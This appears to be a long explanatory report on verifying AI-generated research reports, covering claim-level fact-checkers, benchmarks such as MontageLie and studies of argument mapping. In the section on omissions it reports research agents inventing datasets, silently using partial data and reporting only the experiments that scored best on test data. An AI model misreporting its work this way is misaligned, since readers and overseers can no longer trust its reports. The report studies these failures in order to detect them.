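Kosmos is an AI system that analyses datasets, searches the literature and writes up its discoveries, with a citation for every statement. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to judge the accuracy of 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists didn't see the cited code or papers and had to reproduce the analyses or search the literature themselves, so the results measure the accuracy of the statements, not the quality of their links to evidence.

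| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The counts are reconstructed as the whole numbers that fit the percentages and the total of 102. With only 19 synthesis statements, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but its true size is very uncertain.

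The low figure for synthesis, 57.9%, probably reflects errors in the inference rather than faulty premises. In the published example of the instructions, scientists who judged an interpretation received a summary of the relevant results and had to assume that it was correct. In practice the premises can also be wrong. If a synthesis claim needs two data findings, each right 85.5% of the time, and the inference from them is right 57.9% of the time, the whole argument holds in only about 42% of cases ($0.855^2 \times 0.579$), again assuming independence.

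In one refuted statement, Kosmos concluded that the brains of mice were adapting to cold by changing the make-up of their membranes. It had found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in mice with a lowered body temperature, 30.0% in mice kept warm, and 30.6% in a control group. The reviewing scientist objected that the control group fell in the middle and didn't differ from either of the others, and that such a small shift might do nothing to preserve the membranes. All three percentages could have had correct links to the code that produced them.

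Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also report that evaluators found its claims too strong. Checking each finding separately would miss the first problem, since "the difference between the two groups is statistically significant" can be correct even when the difference has little scientific value.

### True events in a false order

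Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) made false stories out of true events in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

The MontageLie benchmark starts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, listed the events in each summary. A program changed their order, and the model then wrote a new story one event at a time, as if the events had happened in that order. Each summary has four false versions, ranging from the easiest, with 80% to 90% of event pairs in the wrong order, to the hardest, with 5% to 15%. People checked a sample of 200 false stories and found the events intact in at least 98% of them at every level of difficulty.

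The scores below give the chance that a method rates a true summary above a false one, so guessing scores 50.

| Method | What it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts, one at a time | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Sentences, one at a time | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | Facts and the order of events | 65.3 |

FActScore ran on GPT-4o mini too, so a weaker model can't explain why it did no better than chance.

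Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore, the last method in the table, to fix this. It sorts a text's facts into events and descriptions and checks each one against the source. It then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source.

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Here $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events. $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. If a text has four events and one description, all true, but two neighbouring events are swapped, one of the six event pairs is in the wrong order. $S_{EO}$ is then 5/6, and the DoveScore is $0.8 \times \frac{5}{6} + 0.2 \approx 0.87$. FActScore would give the same text a perfect 1.

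DoveScore scored almost 15 points higher than FActScore, but only about as high as the same model did when it read the whole text. On the hardest stories it scored 57.9, slightly below the 59.2 of Qwen3-32B, an open model that also read the whole text.

There seems to be no published retest of MontageLie on stronger models, and current models may well score much higher than 64 when they read the whole text. A better model would help FActScore less, because FActScore never compares one fact with another. The benchmark's stories are machine-written and all in English, so real misinformation may be easier or harder to detect.

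A report on returns is less prone to this kind of error if its claims keep their dates. "The retailer began shipping the product in the new box on 1 July" means the same thing wherever it appears. If the claim is only "the retailer introduced a new box", readers have to infer when this happened from the surrounding sentences, and a checker given only the claim can't do that.

### Facts about different people

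A paragraph can also combine true facts about two people who share a name. Dick Hanley was a swimmer born in 1936, and another Dick Hanley, who worked in American football, died in 1970. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reports that Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, wrote a biography of a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the biography's FActScore was 100%.

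They collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and asked models to write biographies from retrieved passages. They scored the results with an adapted version of FActScore. This version groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone.

In human evaluation, this reduced Llama's score from 94.8% to 78.4% and the score of Tulu, another open model, from 91.9% to 83.2%. Llama had ranked above Tulu under FActScore but now ranked below it. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was better at copying sentences from its sources, but Tulu was better at telling people apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person, and its score fell only from 98.3% to 92.1%. These models are old now, but the fault in the scoring method doesn't depend on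 which model wrote the text.

Careful decontextualisation could also catch the error. "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970" is false, and a checker with the right page would reject it. But this works only if the splitter keeps the meaning that the paragraph gives the name. If it looks up each claim separately and adds the details of whichever Dick Hanley makes it true, it corrects the claims and hides the error. The retailer's agent could make a similar mistake if the product came in two sizes and the agent took the return rate from one and the 20% from the other.

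Grouping facts by person doesn't test the connections between those facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second obviously doesn't explain the first. Chiang and Lee left such errors for later work. The "therefore" in (d) is the same kind of error, but it is much harder to spot because thin boxes could lead to more returns.

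### What the report leaves out

The AI Scientist paper described at the start of this report presented a method as more efficient when it actually used more resources. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an independent test of the system, describes a similar case with different figures.

They asked the system for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. One of its papers described an algorithm as energy-efficient. The evidence was that predictions had become more accurate and training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, but memory use had gone up. The paper didn't discuss how the extra memory affected efficiency, or whether the one-second saving was statistically or practically significant. The case confirms that this type of error occurs, but it doesn't confirm the figures that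 Rasheed and colleagues give for the earlier case.

A checker could correctly pass "training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds" and "predictions became more accurate". It would need to check what else the method consumed to reject "the algorithm is energy-efficient". The system's own reviewing program recommended rejecting all seven papers the system wrote in the test, but according to Beel and colleagues, the program identified none of the truly serious problems.

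*Autonomous Research Agents* argues that any claim about how well an AI system performs should include a cost figure. Two systems can differ little in what they discover even when one costs nine times as much as the other. A report that omits the cost attributes any difference in results to ability, when the larger budget may explain it.

Reports also often omit a comparison that would change how a reader sees a result. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) retested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology. In one, Kosmos proposed that the activity of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. Data on 248 patients seemed to confirm this, since patients with higher scores had more recurrences (a hazard ratio of 2.46, with $p = 0.007$). Nusrat and Nusrat then tried 5,000 random sets of 12 genes from the same data, and 37% of them had an effect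 at least as large. The hazard ratio was correct, but it was weak evidence for these 12 genes in particular. Kosmos's set still beat about 98% of the random ones at ranking patients by risk, so Nusrat and Nusrat classed the hypothesis as uncertain.

The same kind of test supported one of Kosmos's other findings. The activity of a gene called CDO1 predicted how strongly a group of genes in breast cancer cells responded to radiation, and only 0.4% of random genes predicted it equally well. The remaining hypothesis linked DNA repair genes to the response of a tumour-suppressing protein, but most random sets of genes showed a link at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call this hypothesis false, but they tested it on only four cell lines, so "unsupported" would be fairer.

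A report can also omit how the agent chose its results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both sometimes invented datasets or used only part of the data they had, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote. When choosing which experiments to report, both also favoured those that scored best on the test data, even if they had done poorly in training or validation.

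Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method, each with a long-run accuracy of 70%, and tests each version on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average, by chance alone. A paper that reports only this version can link its score to a real run in the log, and a checker would confirm that the numbers match. But the extra 2.7 points would probably vanish in a new test, and a reader can't see why without knowing about the other 19 runs.

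Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find faults like these. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Which facts go missing can matter more than how many. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between AI agents, warns that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even when many survive. To check for this, it gives a model the complete list of facts from a news article and the ones that survived, whereas a reader of a deep research report has only the surviving facts.

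A score that counts all claims equally barely responds to such losses. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) used a model to either remove or falsify the most important information in answers to questions. Answers to open-ended questions averaged about 29 claims. If falsifying the key information makes one of them wrong, factual precision falls by about 3.4 points, the same as for a trivial mistake. Removing the key information left about 20 claims, and if all of those have support, precision is still 100%. VeriScore's recall would reflect the shorter length of the answer but not the loss of its main point.

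Some omissions are easy to repair once noticed. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined news previews that mislead by leaving out important conditions, often without stating anything false. Adding the missing background often prevented the wrong inference. In the retailer's report, a sentence about the longer return period would repair the omission.

### Can the conclusion be judged as one more claim?

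Conclusion (d) is also a claim, and the retailer's record already lists it, so a checker could judge it along with the others. The Kosmos evaluation partly supports this, because the scientists judged synthesis statements one by one and explained what was wrong with them. They could do so because they had a summary of the results behind each statement. A checker also can't judge a conclusion that never reaches the list, and a filter like Nomad's would discard (d).

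Models have more trouble than people might expect with claims that combine several facts. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote false claims whose most prominent part is correct. An invented example is "Returns rose to 5.2% in July, when every order went out in the new box." The 5.2% is easy to confirm. But if the warehouse was still using up old boxes until 12 July, the rest is false, and a checker can only discover that by comparing the warehouse's records with the order dates.

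To make such claims, the researchers had a model build a three-layer graph from a true claim and its evidence. The bottom layer held single facts, and the upper layers held relations between facts and conclusions drawn from them. The researchers corrupted one item in an upper layer and left the single facts unchanged. People then removed claims that were ambiguous or happened to be true. The table gives results for three of the eight commercial models the researchers tested. "Simple errors" are false claims from existing datasets, usually with one obvious detail changed, and "combined errors" are the claims made with the graph.

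| Model | Evidence | True claims accepted | Simple errors rejected | Combined errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Clinical trials | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Charts | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clinical trials | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Charts | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Clinical trials | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Charts | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

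All eight models did worse on combined errors in every dataset. GPT-5.4 lost only about five points here, and newer models may lose less. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected almost half of the true claims about charts, so part of their success came from rejecting many claims of every kind.

In the next experiment, which is the closest test of the reply, Liu and colleagues gave the models the relevant single facts from the bottom of the graph, much as a claim record would. This didn't consistently improve the models' performance, though adding the relations between the facts helped somewhat. When the conclusions were added too, the models scored almost perfectly on two of the three datasets, but they then only had to compare the claim with an answer they already had. So a list of verified claims doesn't by itself help a model judge what follows from them.

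Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem either. When told to split each claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence supported every part, Gemini 3.0 Flash caught more combined errors but also rejected more true claims. Training a small model on examples of this kind also made it reject more claims but didn't improve its reasoning.

The same trade-off applies to (d). A strict checker would reject it even if the return period had never changed, because a rise after the box changed doesn't entail that the box caused it. But that checker would also reject a true causal claim with the same sort of evidence, while a lenient checker would accept both. To tell them apart, a checker would have to search for other things that changed in July, and nothing in the first three claims indicates what to look for.

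Some errors are implied rather than stated in any sentence, so they aren't on the list of claims to check. The false story about Amy can imply that her outing provoked Mike without stating it. A checker could write out the order of every pair of events and test each pair, but 30 events make 435 pairs, most of which don't matter.

If a report has to state its assumptions, an omission can become a claim that a checker can test. The warrant for (d) includes the assumption that nothing else that affects returns changed between June and July. The retailer's announcement of the longer return period would refute that assumption. Confirming it is much harder, because a search that finds no other change may have missed one.

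## Does argument mapping improve how people evaluate reasoning?

A reader of the retailer's report had no reason to ask about the return period, because the agent never stated that (d) depends on nothing else having changed. An argument map, which shows which claims support or oppose which others, is meant to make such assumptions visible. Teachers have used maps mainly to train students, and courses built around making maps seem to improve reasoning. Far fewer experiments have tested whether a finished map helps people without that experience, and most readers of an AI agent's report would never have made a map.

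### How a map works

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) describe the notation they taught at Princeton University. The conclusion goes at the top. A reason is a group of claims under a green bracket labelled "because", and an objection is a group under a red bracket labelled "however". Claims share a bracket if they support the conclusion only when taken together. A dashed border marks a premise the author left unstated.

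In words, with square brackets for the unstated premises, a map of (d) could look like this:

```
(d) The thinner box caused the rise in returns.

The argument that the new box caused the rise in returns depends on four premises that work only together: (a) returns rose from 4.0% in June to 5.2% in July, after the box change; (b) the new box is 20% thinner than the old one; [e] a thinner box can cause more returns because it protects goods less; and [f] nothing else that could have caused the rise changed.

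            BECAUSE (these work only together)
              (c) The product page still showed the old box on 3 July.
              [A new photograph could have caused more returns.]

            HOWEVER (these work only together)
              The retailer extended its return period
              from 14 days to 30.
              [A longer return period can cause more returns.]
```

Premises [e] and [f] are the warrant for (d), written out as claims. The objection about the return period attaches to [f] rather than to (d), so a reader can see which assumption it defeats. Claim (c) is also under [f]. It rules out one other explanation, but only for the first days of July.

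How a map groups premises affects how strong the argument looks. Suppose an argument has two independent premises, each 80% likely to be true. If the conclusion needs both, the argument holds 64% of the time ($0.8^2$). If either is enough, it holds 96% of the time ($1 - 0.2^2$). A map that shows two linked premises as separate reasons therefore makes an argument look much stronger than it is. Twardy (2004), in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, calls this his students' most common error and says even very bright students made it surprisingly often.

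Twardy's students learned two rules for catching such mistakes, both devised by his colleague Neil Thomason. The "Rabbit Rule" is that nobody can draw a conclusion about rabbits from premises that don't mention rabbits, so every important term in the conclusion must appear in each reason. The important terms in claim (d) are the thinner box, the rise in returns, and causing. The thinner box is in (b) and the rise is in (a), but neither mentions a cause, so the reader should look for something like [e] and [f]. The second rule, "Holding Hands", is that every important term in a premise must appear again in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion. It catches premises that contribute nothing. For example, "Socrates is a man" and "All elephants are mortal" contain both terms of "Socrates is mortal" but don't connect.

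The rules are easy to apply, and a program could probably do much of the matching. But they only compare words, so the map above would pass even if [f] were false.

### From Wigmore's charts to software

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore finished a treatise on evidence in 1904 but felt that something was missing from it. He then devised charts in which shapes stand for facts, claims, explanations and refutations, and lines stand for the reasoning between them. He labeled the shapes with numbers instead of writing out the claims, so readers had to look up each claim in a list. Lawyers had almost forgotten the charts by the 1960s, but scholars of evidence later revived them.

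The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his model, (a) and (b) are the data for the claim (d), and the warrant permits the step from the data to the claim. The warrant can have backing, such as tests in which goods broke more often in thin boxes. The claim can include a qualifier ("probably") and a rebuttal ("unless the return period also changed"). Toulmin gave the warrant a separate place in the diagram, whereas the Princeton notation treats it as another premise under the bracket.

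Either way, a diagram can show where an assumption belongs without showing whether it is sound. *Using Critical Questions to Evaluate Written and Oral Arguments* (2018) criticizes Toulmin's model for this and proposes teaching students which questions to ask about each kind of argument. For a causal claim like (d), an obvious question is what else could have produced the effect.

Argument maps spread slowly in teaching, partly because correcting one on paper meant redrawing it. In the late 1990s, a University of Melbourne team led by Tim van Gelder developed Reason!Able, a program that puts whole sentences in boxes and rearranges the map whenever a student moves a box. Most of the early evidence on argument mapping comes from courses that used this program.

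### Do people who learn to make maps reason better?

Students on the Melbourne courses spent most of a semester mapping arguments from short texts. They took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, a multiple-choice test, at the beginning and again at the end. According to van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, scores rose by about 20%. To compare gains across different tests, researchers divide them by the spread of the scores:

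$$d = \frac{\text{average score after} - \text{average score before}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Students in the Melbourne course gained about 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student's final score was higher than about 81% of the class's starting scores.

Twardy was one of the sceptics. Philosophers at Monash University, where he worked, had accepted a challenge to compare their students' gains with those at nearby Melbourne, and found that theirs were much smaller. He suspected that van Gelder's enthusiasm for his own method explained much of the difference, so he took over the lectures for a class of about 135. The gain was 0.72, compared with about 0.8 in van Gelder's years. This is good evidence that enthusiasm wasn't the whole explanation, although van Gelder still taught two of the nine discussion groups. Twardy gave half the class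 one version of the test first and half the other, so an easier second version can't explain the gain either. But he had no control group, so he could only compare his class with other courses, which had different teachers and students.

*Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007) pooled results from 52 studies of undergraduates, including the Melbourne courses. The table shows the average gain over one semester, in standard deviations.

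| Type of course | Results pooled | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, with maps | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| The same, with a lot of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, without maps | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Critical thinking in another department | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Philosophy with no critical thinking course | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
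| Other subjects with no critical thinking teaching | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

The seven results in the second row seem to be included in the ten in the first row, because the thesis's categories add up to its stated total of 119 only if they are. The mapping figure therefore comes largely from intensive courses. The table leaves out one category, courses in other subjects with some critical thinking teaching, which gained 0.26.

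Students on courses with argument maps gained twice as much as those on philosophy departments' critical thinking courses without them. But the courses differed in other ways, and teaching method can matter a lot even without maps. Two of the six philosophy results were unusually high, one from a logic course and the other from a course taught by the Keller Plan, in which students work through units at their own pace and must master each before starting the next. Without them, the philosophy average falls from 0.26 to 0.19.

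The meta-analysis isn't independent of the Melbourne team. Van Gelder suggested the project and supervised the thesis, and his colleagues had already collected much of the data. He later pooled 26 studies and got similar results, about 0.7 overall and 0.85 for the 15 most intensive courses. He noted at the time that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a critical thinking course with maps or a similar course without them.

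Self-selection is hard to rule out without random assignment. Álvarez Ortiz points out that students who choose philosophy may already be inclined to improve their reasoning, and the same could be true of students who sign up for a semester of mapping. A test at the start measures their initial skill, but not how fast they would have improved without the course.

### The Princeton seminar

Cullen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by adding a control group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took their seminar, in groups of 15. The 56 control students were also first-years at Princeton, and the researchers mainly sought students who had wanted to take the seminar but hadn't got a place. Both groups took two tests, 85 days apart, made up of logical reasoning sections from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

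Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and control students answered 0.5 more. The difference between the groups was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.04. Part of this difference probably arose because the seminar students began slightly behind, and students with low first scores tended to gain more. Adjusting for this reduced the difference in gains from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still too large to explain by chance.

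The LSAT result is more convincing than the earlier ones because the California test has weaknesses. Its items don't measure one skill consistently, and its two versions share some questions but aren't equivalent. Cullen and colleagues report that when students in other mapping studies took both tests, the effect on the LSAT was a third as large. The gains that van Gelder and Twardy measured may therefore overstate how much students' general reasoning improved. Twardy argues that a test of short logic puzzles is nothing like mapping a passage of prose, so his students must have learned something general. That is reasonable, but practice with the test itself could also have helped them.

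Cullen and colleagues also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 from a large lecture course on the same readings and topics. A grader who didn't know who wrote the essays or what the study was about scored them for structure, accuracy and understanding of the arguments. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, though with only 15 of them the true difference could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48. This is useful evidence that the benefits carried over to ordinary prose.

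The course was designed to give students at least ten hours of practice a week for 12 weeks. Three instructors helped them in class, and they received written comments on their maps every week. The control students had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues therefore say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the diagrams. A course with the same hours and feedback, but with written outlines instead of maps, might have helped students improve as much.

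A small trial found some evidence that it does. In *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011), a team at the University of Galway divided 81 psychology students into a mapping group, a group that learned to write hierarchical outlines, and a control group. After eight weeks, the mapping group scored higher than the control group on evaluation and inductive reasoning. The outlining group scored higher than the control group on analysis and inductive reasoning.

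van der Brugge, who helped to run the Princeton study, reached a similar view after reviewing a project in Melbourne in 2011 and 2012. That project combined mapping with other proven teaching techniques in the hope of dramatic gains, but its results were mixed. She concluded that maps probably work by helping teachers teach. A map shows the instructor exactly how a student has misunderstood an argument, as when two premises that need each other appear as separate reasons, and the instructor can then correct it. A manager reading the retailer's report has nobody to do that.

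### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts also have to explain how they got from incomplete evidence to a conclusion. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, ran a programme called CREATE that paid four academic teams to build software to help groups of analysts reason better. Two of the teams, SWARM and BARD, reported large improvements.

The SWARM team built an online platform where groups reason together and draft a report, using a procedure called "Contending Analyses". In *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), professional analysts working in groups on the platform wrote better-reasoned reports than analysts using their organisations' normal methods. The difference was 1.37 standard deviations, about twice the difference at Princeton. But the improvement could have come from the group work, the procedure or the software,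 so it can't be credited to argument maps.

BARD does use diagrams, though not argument maps. Its users build a Bayesian network, in which an arrow means that one thing affects the probability of another. In an argument map, an arrow or bracket means that one claim is a reason to believe another. The difference is important when an effect has several possible causes. Suppose that the thinner box and the longer return period each had a 30% chance of raising returns, independently of each other, and that nothing else could have raised them. Once returns have risen, the chance that the box contributed is

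$$\frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7^2} \approx 59\%$$

If the retailer then confirms that the longer return period raised returns, the chance that the box also contributed drops back to 30%. People find this adjustment hard, but a Bayesian network makes it automatically. In an argument map, the "however" under [f] would show that (d) had become less likely, but not by how much.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports an experiment in which 256 people were randomly assigned to work alone or in one of 25 BARD teams. Those working alone had Google's office software and could use pen-and-paper techniques. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three probability problems, each designed to elicit a particular mistake. The BARD teams scored between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations higher than the people working alone.

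These are very large effects, but the conditions suited the system. The BARD team wrote the problems and included the probabilities that a network needs, which a report on returns would seldom provide. BARD users were also trained online to use the system and worked in groups with structured discussion, while the others worked alone. In earlier experiments by the same team, building networks improved the reasoning of people working alone by about 0.8 standard deviations, and even a small amount of structured discussion improved the networks people drew by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. The networks and the discussion therefore probably both contributed to the gain.

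IARPA also tried to test all four teams' systems independently, using volunteers who were paid little or nothing. So many dropped out, whichever system they were using, that IARPA ended the experiment early without any useful data. The BARD team paid its own participants properly, so its method could work well in its own experiment and still be too much trouble for people who have a choice about using it.

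### Does a finished map help a reader?

None of these studies tested whether a finished map helps someone who only reads it, as the reader of an AI agent's report would. The closest experiments are by Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (2010), students had ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, either as text or as a map. Those given a map remembered more of the argument than those given text, whether or not the map was in colour, but didn't understand it any better.

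*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports two further experiments that repeated the comparison. The first used the same topic, with 131 students who studied either in a lecture hall or alone in a booth. The second used an argument about whether aggression has biological causes. It began with 286 students, and 199 came back for another test a week later. The table gives average scores.

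| Test | Text | Map | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at once, computers, lecture hall | 5.8 | 8.0 | 28 |
| Recall at once, computers, booth | 4.3 | 6.2 | 28 |
| Recall at once, aggression, 30 claims | 7.8 | 10.8 | 24 |
| Recall at once, aggression, 50 claims | 5.3 | 6.5 | 24 |
| Recall after a week, aggression, 30 claims | 6.3 | 7.6 | 24 |
| Recall after a week, aggression, 50 claims | 3.9 | 4.1 | 24 |
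| Comprehension, computers, lecture hall | 7.1 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Comprehension, computers, booth | 7.4 | 6.5 | 12 |

Students who read argument maps remembered more immediately afterward in every comparison. After a week, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The recall test may also have favored these students, because its format was close to how a map presents an argument. Students saw a claim followed by "Because" or "But" and had to fill in the reason or objection.

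The comprehension scores are more relevant to a reader who has to judge a report. Students had to say whether each of 12 statements from the argument supported or opposed the main claim, so guessing would earn 6 on average. After ten minutes with a map, students scored about 6.6, barely better than guessing. Students with text scored slightly higher, though that difference could also be due to chance.

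Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the students were memorising for a test rather than trying to understand, and that a single 50-minute lecture on critical thinking and maps may have been too little preparation. The notation may also have made this question harder than it looks. A map labels each claim by its relation to the one above it, so the reader has to work out that an objection to an objection counts in favour of the conclusion. In the packaging map, the return period is an objection to [f], which supports (d), so the return period counts against (d).

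In a third experiment, 136 students read an argument about gun rights. Some then filled in 12 blank boxes in a map, some filled in 12 blank lines in an indented outline, and the rest wrote a summary. On a recall test marked out of 24, the map group averaged 9.4, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8. The map and outline groups both did clearly better than the summary group, but Dwyer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. They conclude that arranging claims in levels may matter more than the boxes and arrows. If so, an agent could get much of the benefit from an indented list like the one for (d), which needs no special software and fits on a phone.

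These experiments tested memory and basic comprehension, not whether people could judge an argument's soundness or notice a flaw planted in it. In the maths study described earlier, students did have to find a faulty step, and those with a diagram did better. But each link in those diagrams was a calculation that a student could redo. A reader can't check [f] that way, because it is a claim about everything else that happened in July.

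The notation could be an obstacle for untrained readers. Twardy's students knew the Rabbit Rule by heart, but for the first half of the semester they regularly handed in maps that broke it, usually because they had filled in the missing premise in their heads without noticing. A manager seeing a map for the first time is unlikely to realise that one bracket over four claims means that all four must hold. Writing this out would be safer, as in "if any one of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow".

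Size is another problem. Recall was much worse with 50 claims than with 30 in both formats, and the map's average advantage fell from 3.1 points to 1.2, though this could be due to chance. Some of PaperTrail's users found its display cluttered, and a map of every claim in a deep research report would probably be just as cluttered. A map of only the few claims that the main conclusion depends on would be easier to use.

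The quality of even a small map depends on its author. An agent without information about the longer return period would omit it from the map, as it did from the report. But if the agent followed the convention for unstated premises, the map would show [f] in its own box, and a manager who remembered announcing the new return policy could reject that premise.

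## Can the reasoning between claims be recorded and checked too?

VeriGraph's *infer* command records an inference link, and an argument map displays it, but somebody still has to judge whether the conclusion follows. That takes four steps:

1. List the premises.
2. State the warrant, written out as claims.
3. Grant all of these and ask whether the conclusion follows.
4. Look for facts that would defeat the inference.

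The map of (d) already covers the first two. The main premises are (a) and (b), and the warrant consists of [e], that a thinner box can cause more returns, and [f], that no other possible cause of the rise changed.

The third step reveals a gap even if all four are true, because the rise could have been due to chance. With 4,000 orders in June and 4,500 in July, chance would produce a difference of 1.2 points less than 1% of the time. The reader can therefore reasonably add "the rise wasn't chance" as another premise, and (d) then follows.

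The fourth step is harder because it means looking outside the report. The reader can search for other changes, such as the longer return period, and can also ask what else would be true if (d) were. If thin boxes caused the rise, more customers should have reported damaged goods in July. If damage reports stayed flat while "changed my mind" returns climbed, (d) is doubtful, even if the reader doesn't know about the new return period.

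### Judging claims together

Many checkers judge each claim by itself and assume that the sources don't conflict. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) instead builds one probability model over all the claims in a text and the passages retrieved for them. A language model compares claims with passages, and passages with one another, and records whether one entails or contradicts the other and how strongly. Each claim starts with a probability of 50% and each passage with a much higher one, for example 99%, which the user can lower for an unreliable source. The program then computes the probability of each claim given everything else, and counts the claim as supported if that probability is above 50%.

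In one example, a passage entails a claim with strength 0.8 and another contradicts it with strength 0.9. If both passages are certainly true, the claim's probability is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31$$

If each passage has a 1% chance of being false, this rises to 0.32, the paper's figure. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59, although the third passage has no direct bearing on the claim. A supplier's notice, a trade article and a correction to the article could affect (b) in the same way.

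On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, FactReasoner reached an F1 of 0.83 and FActScore 0.73, both using Llama 3.1 70B. Letting a passage found for one claim count for or against other claims helped, since a version that compared each claim only with its own retrieved passages scored 0.71. The relations between passages don't seem to explain the gain, because a version without them also scored 0.83.

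Checking a text this way takes a lot of computation. With 31 claims and three different passages for each, the full version makes about 2,900 comparisons between claims and passages and another 8,600 between passages. FActScore needs 31 calls to its model for the same claims.

FactReasoner doesn't compare a report's claims with one another, so it can't test the step from (a) and (b) to (d). Comparing them in pairs wouldn't be enough. None of (a), (b), [e] and [f] alone entails or contradicts (d), so each would be labeled neutral when paired with it. The model would need a relation that takes several premises at once.

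### Keeping a claim only with its premises

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* changes the filter that deletes doubtful claims so that it can't keep a conclusion whose premises it has deleted. The paper calls an ordered list of claims coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the question, accepted background knowledge, and the claims before it.

GPT-4o first draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter then removes every claim whose risk score is above a cut-off, along with any claim that depends on a removed one. Suppose the risk scores are 0.5 for (a), 0.1 for (b) and (c), and 0.2 for (d), and the cut-off is 0.3. The ordinary filter deletes only (a), but the new one also deletes (d) because it depends on (a).

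As before, the cut-off comes from labelled examples. Annotators produced some of the labels by judging whether a claim would be true if everything it depended on were true. This judgment is the third step in checking an inference.

On competition maths problems, the method could make 90% of the filtered solutions coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The ordinary filter missed its targets for coherent factuality. The researchers also set both filters to a 95% target and asked a GPT model to complete the filtered solutions. Its error rate was 10% with solutions from the new filter and 26% with solutions from the ordinary one, compared with 28% when it solved the problems from scratch.

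The method suits maths because a solution usually states what each step depends on. GPT-4o had trouble with longer solutions. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained circular dependencies, because one fact about a person's life seldom depends on another.

A report on returns falls in between. The graph would contain only the report's claims, so [f] would be missing, and strict annotators would reject (d) and almost every other causal claim like it. A filter trained on their labels would probably delete most of the conclusions that a manager wants to read.

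### Rules about the shape of an argument

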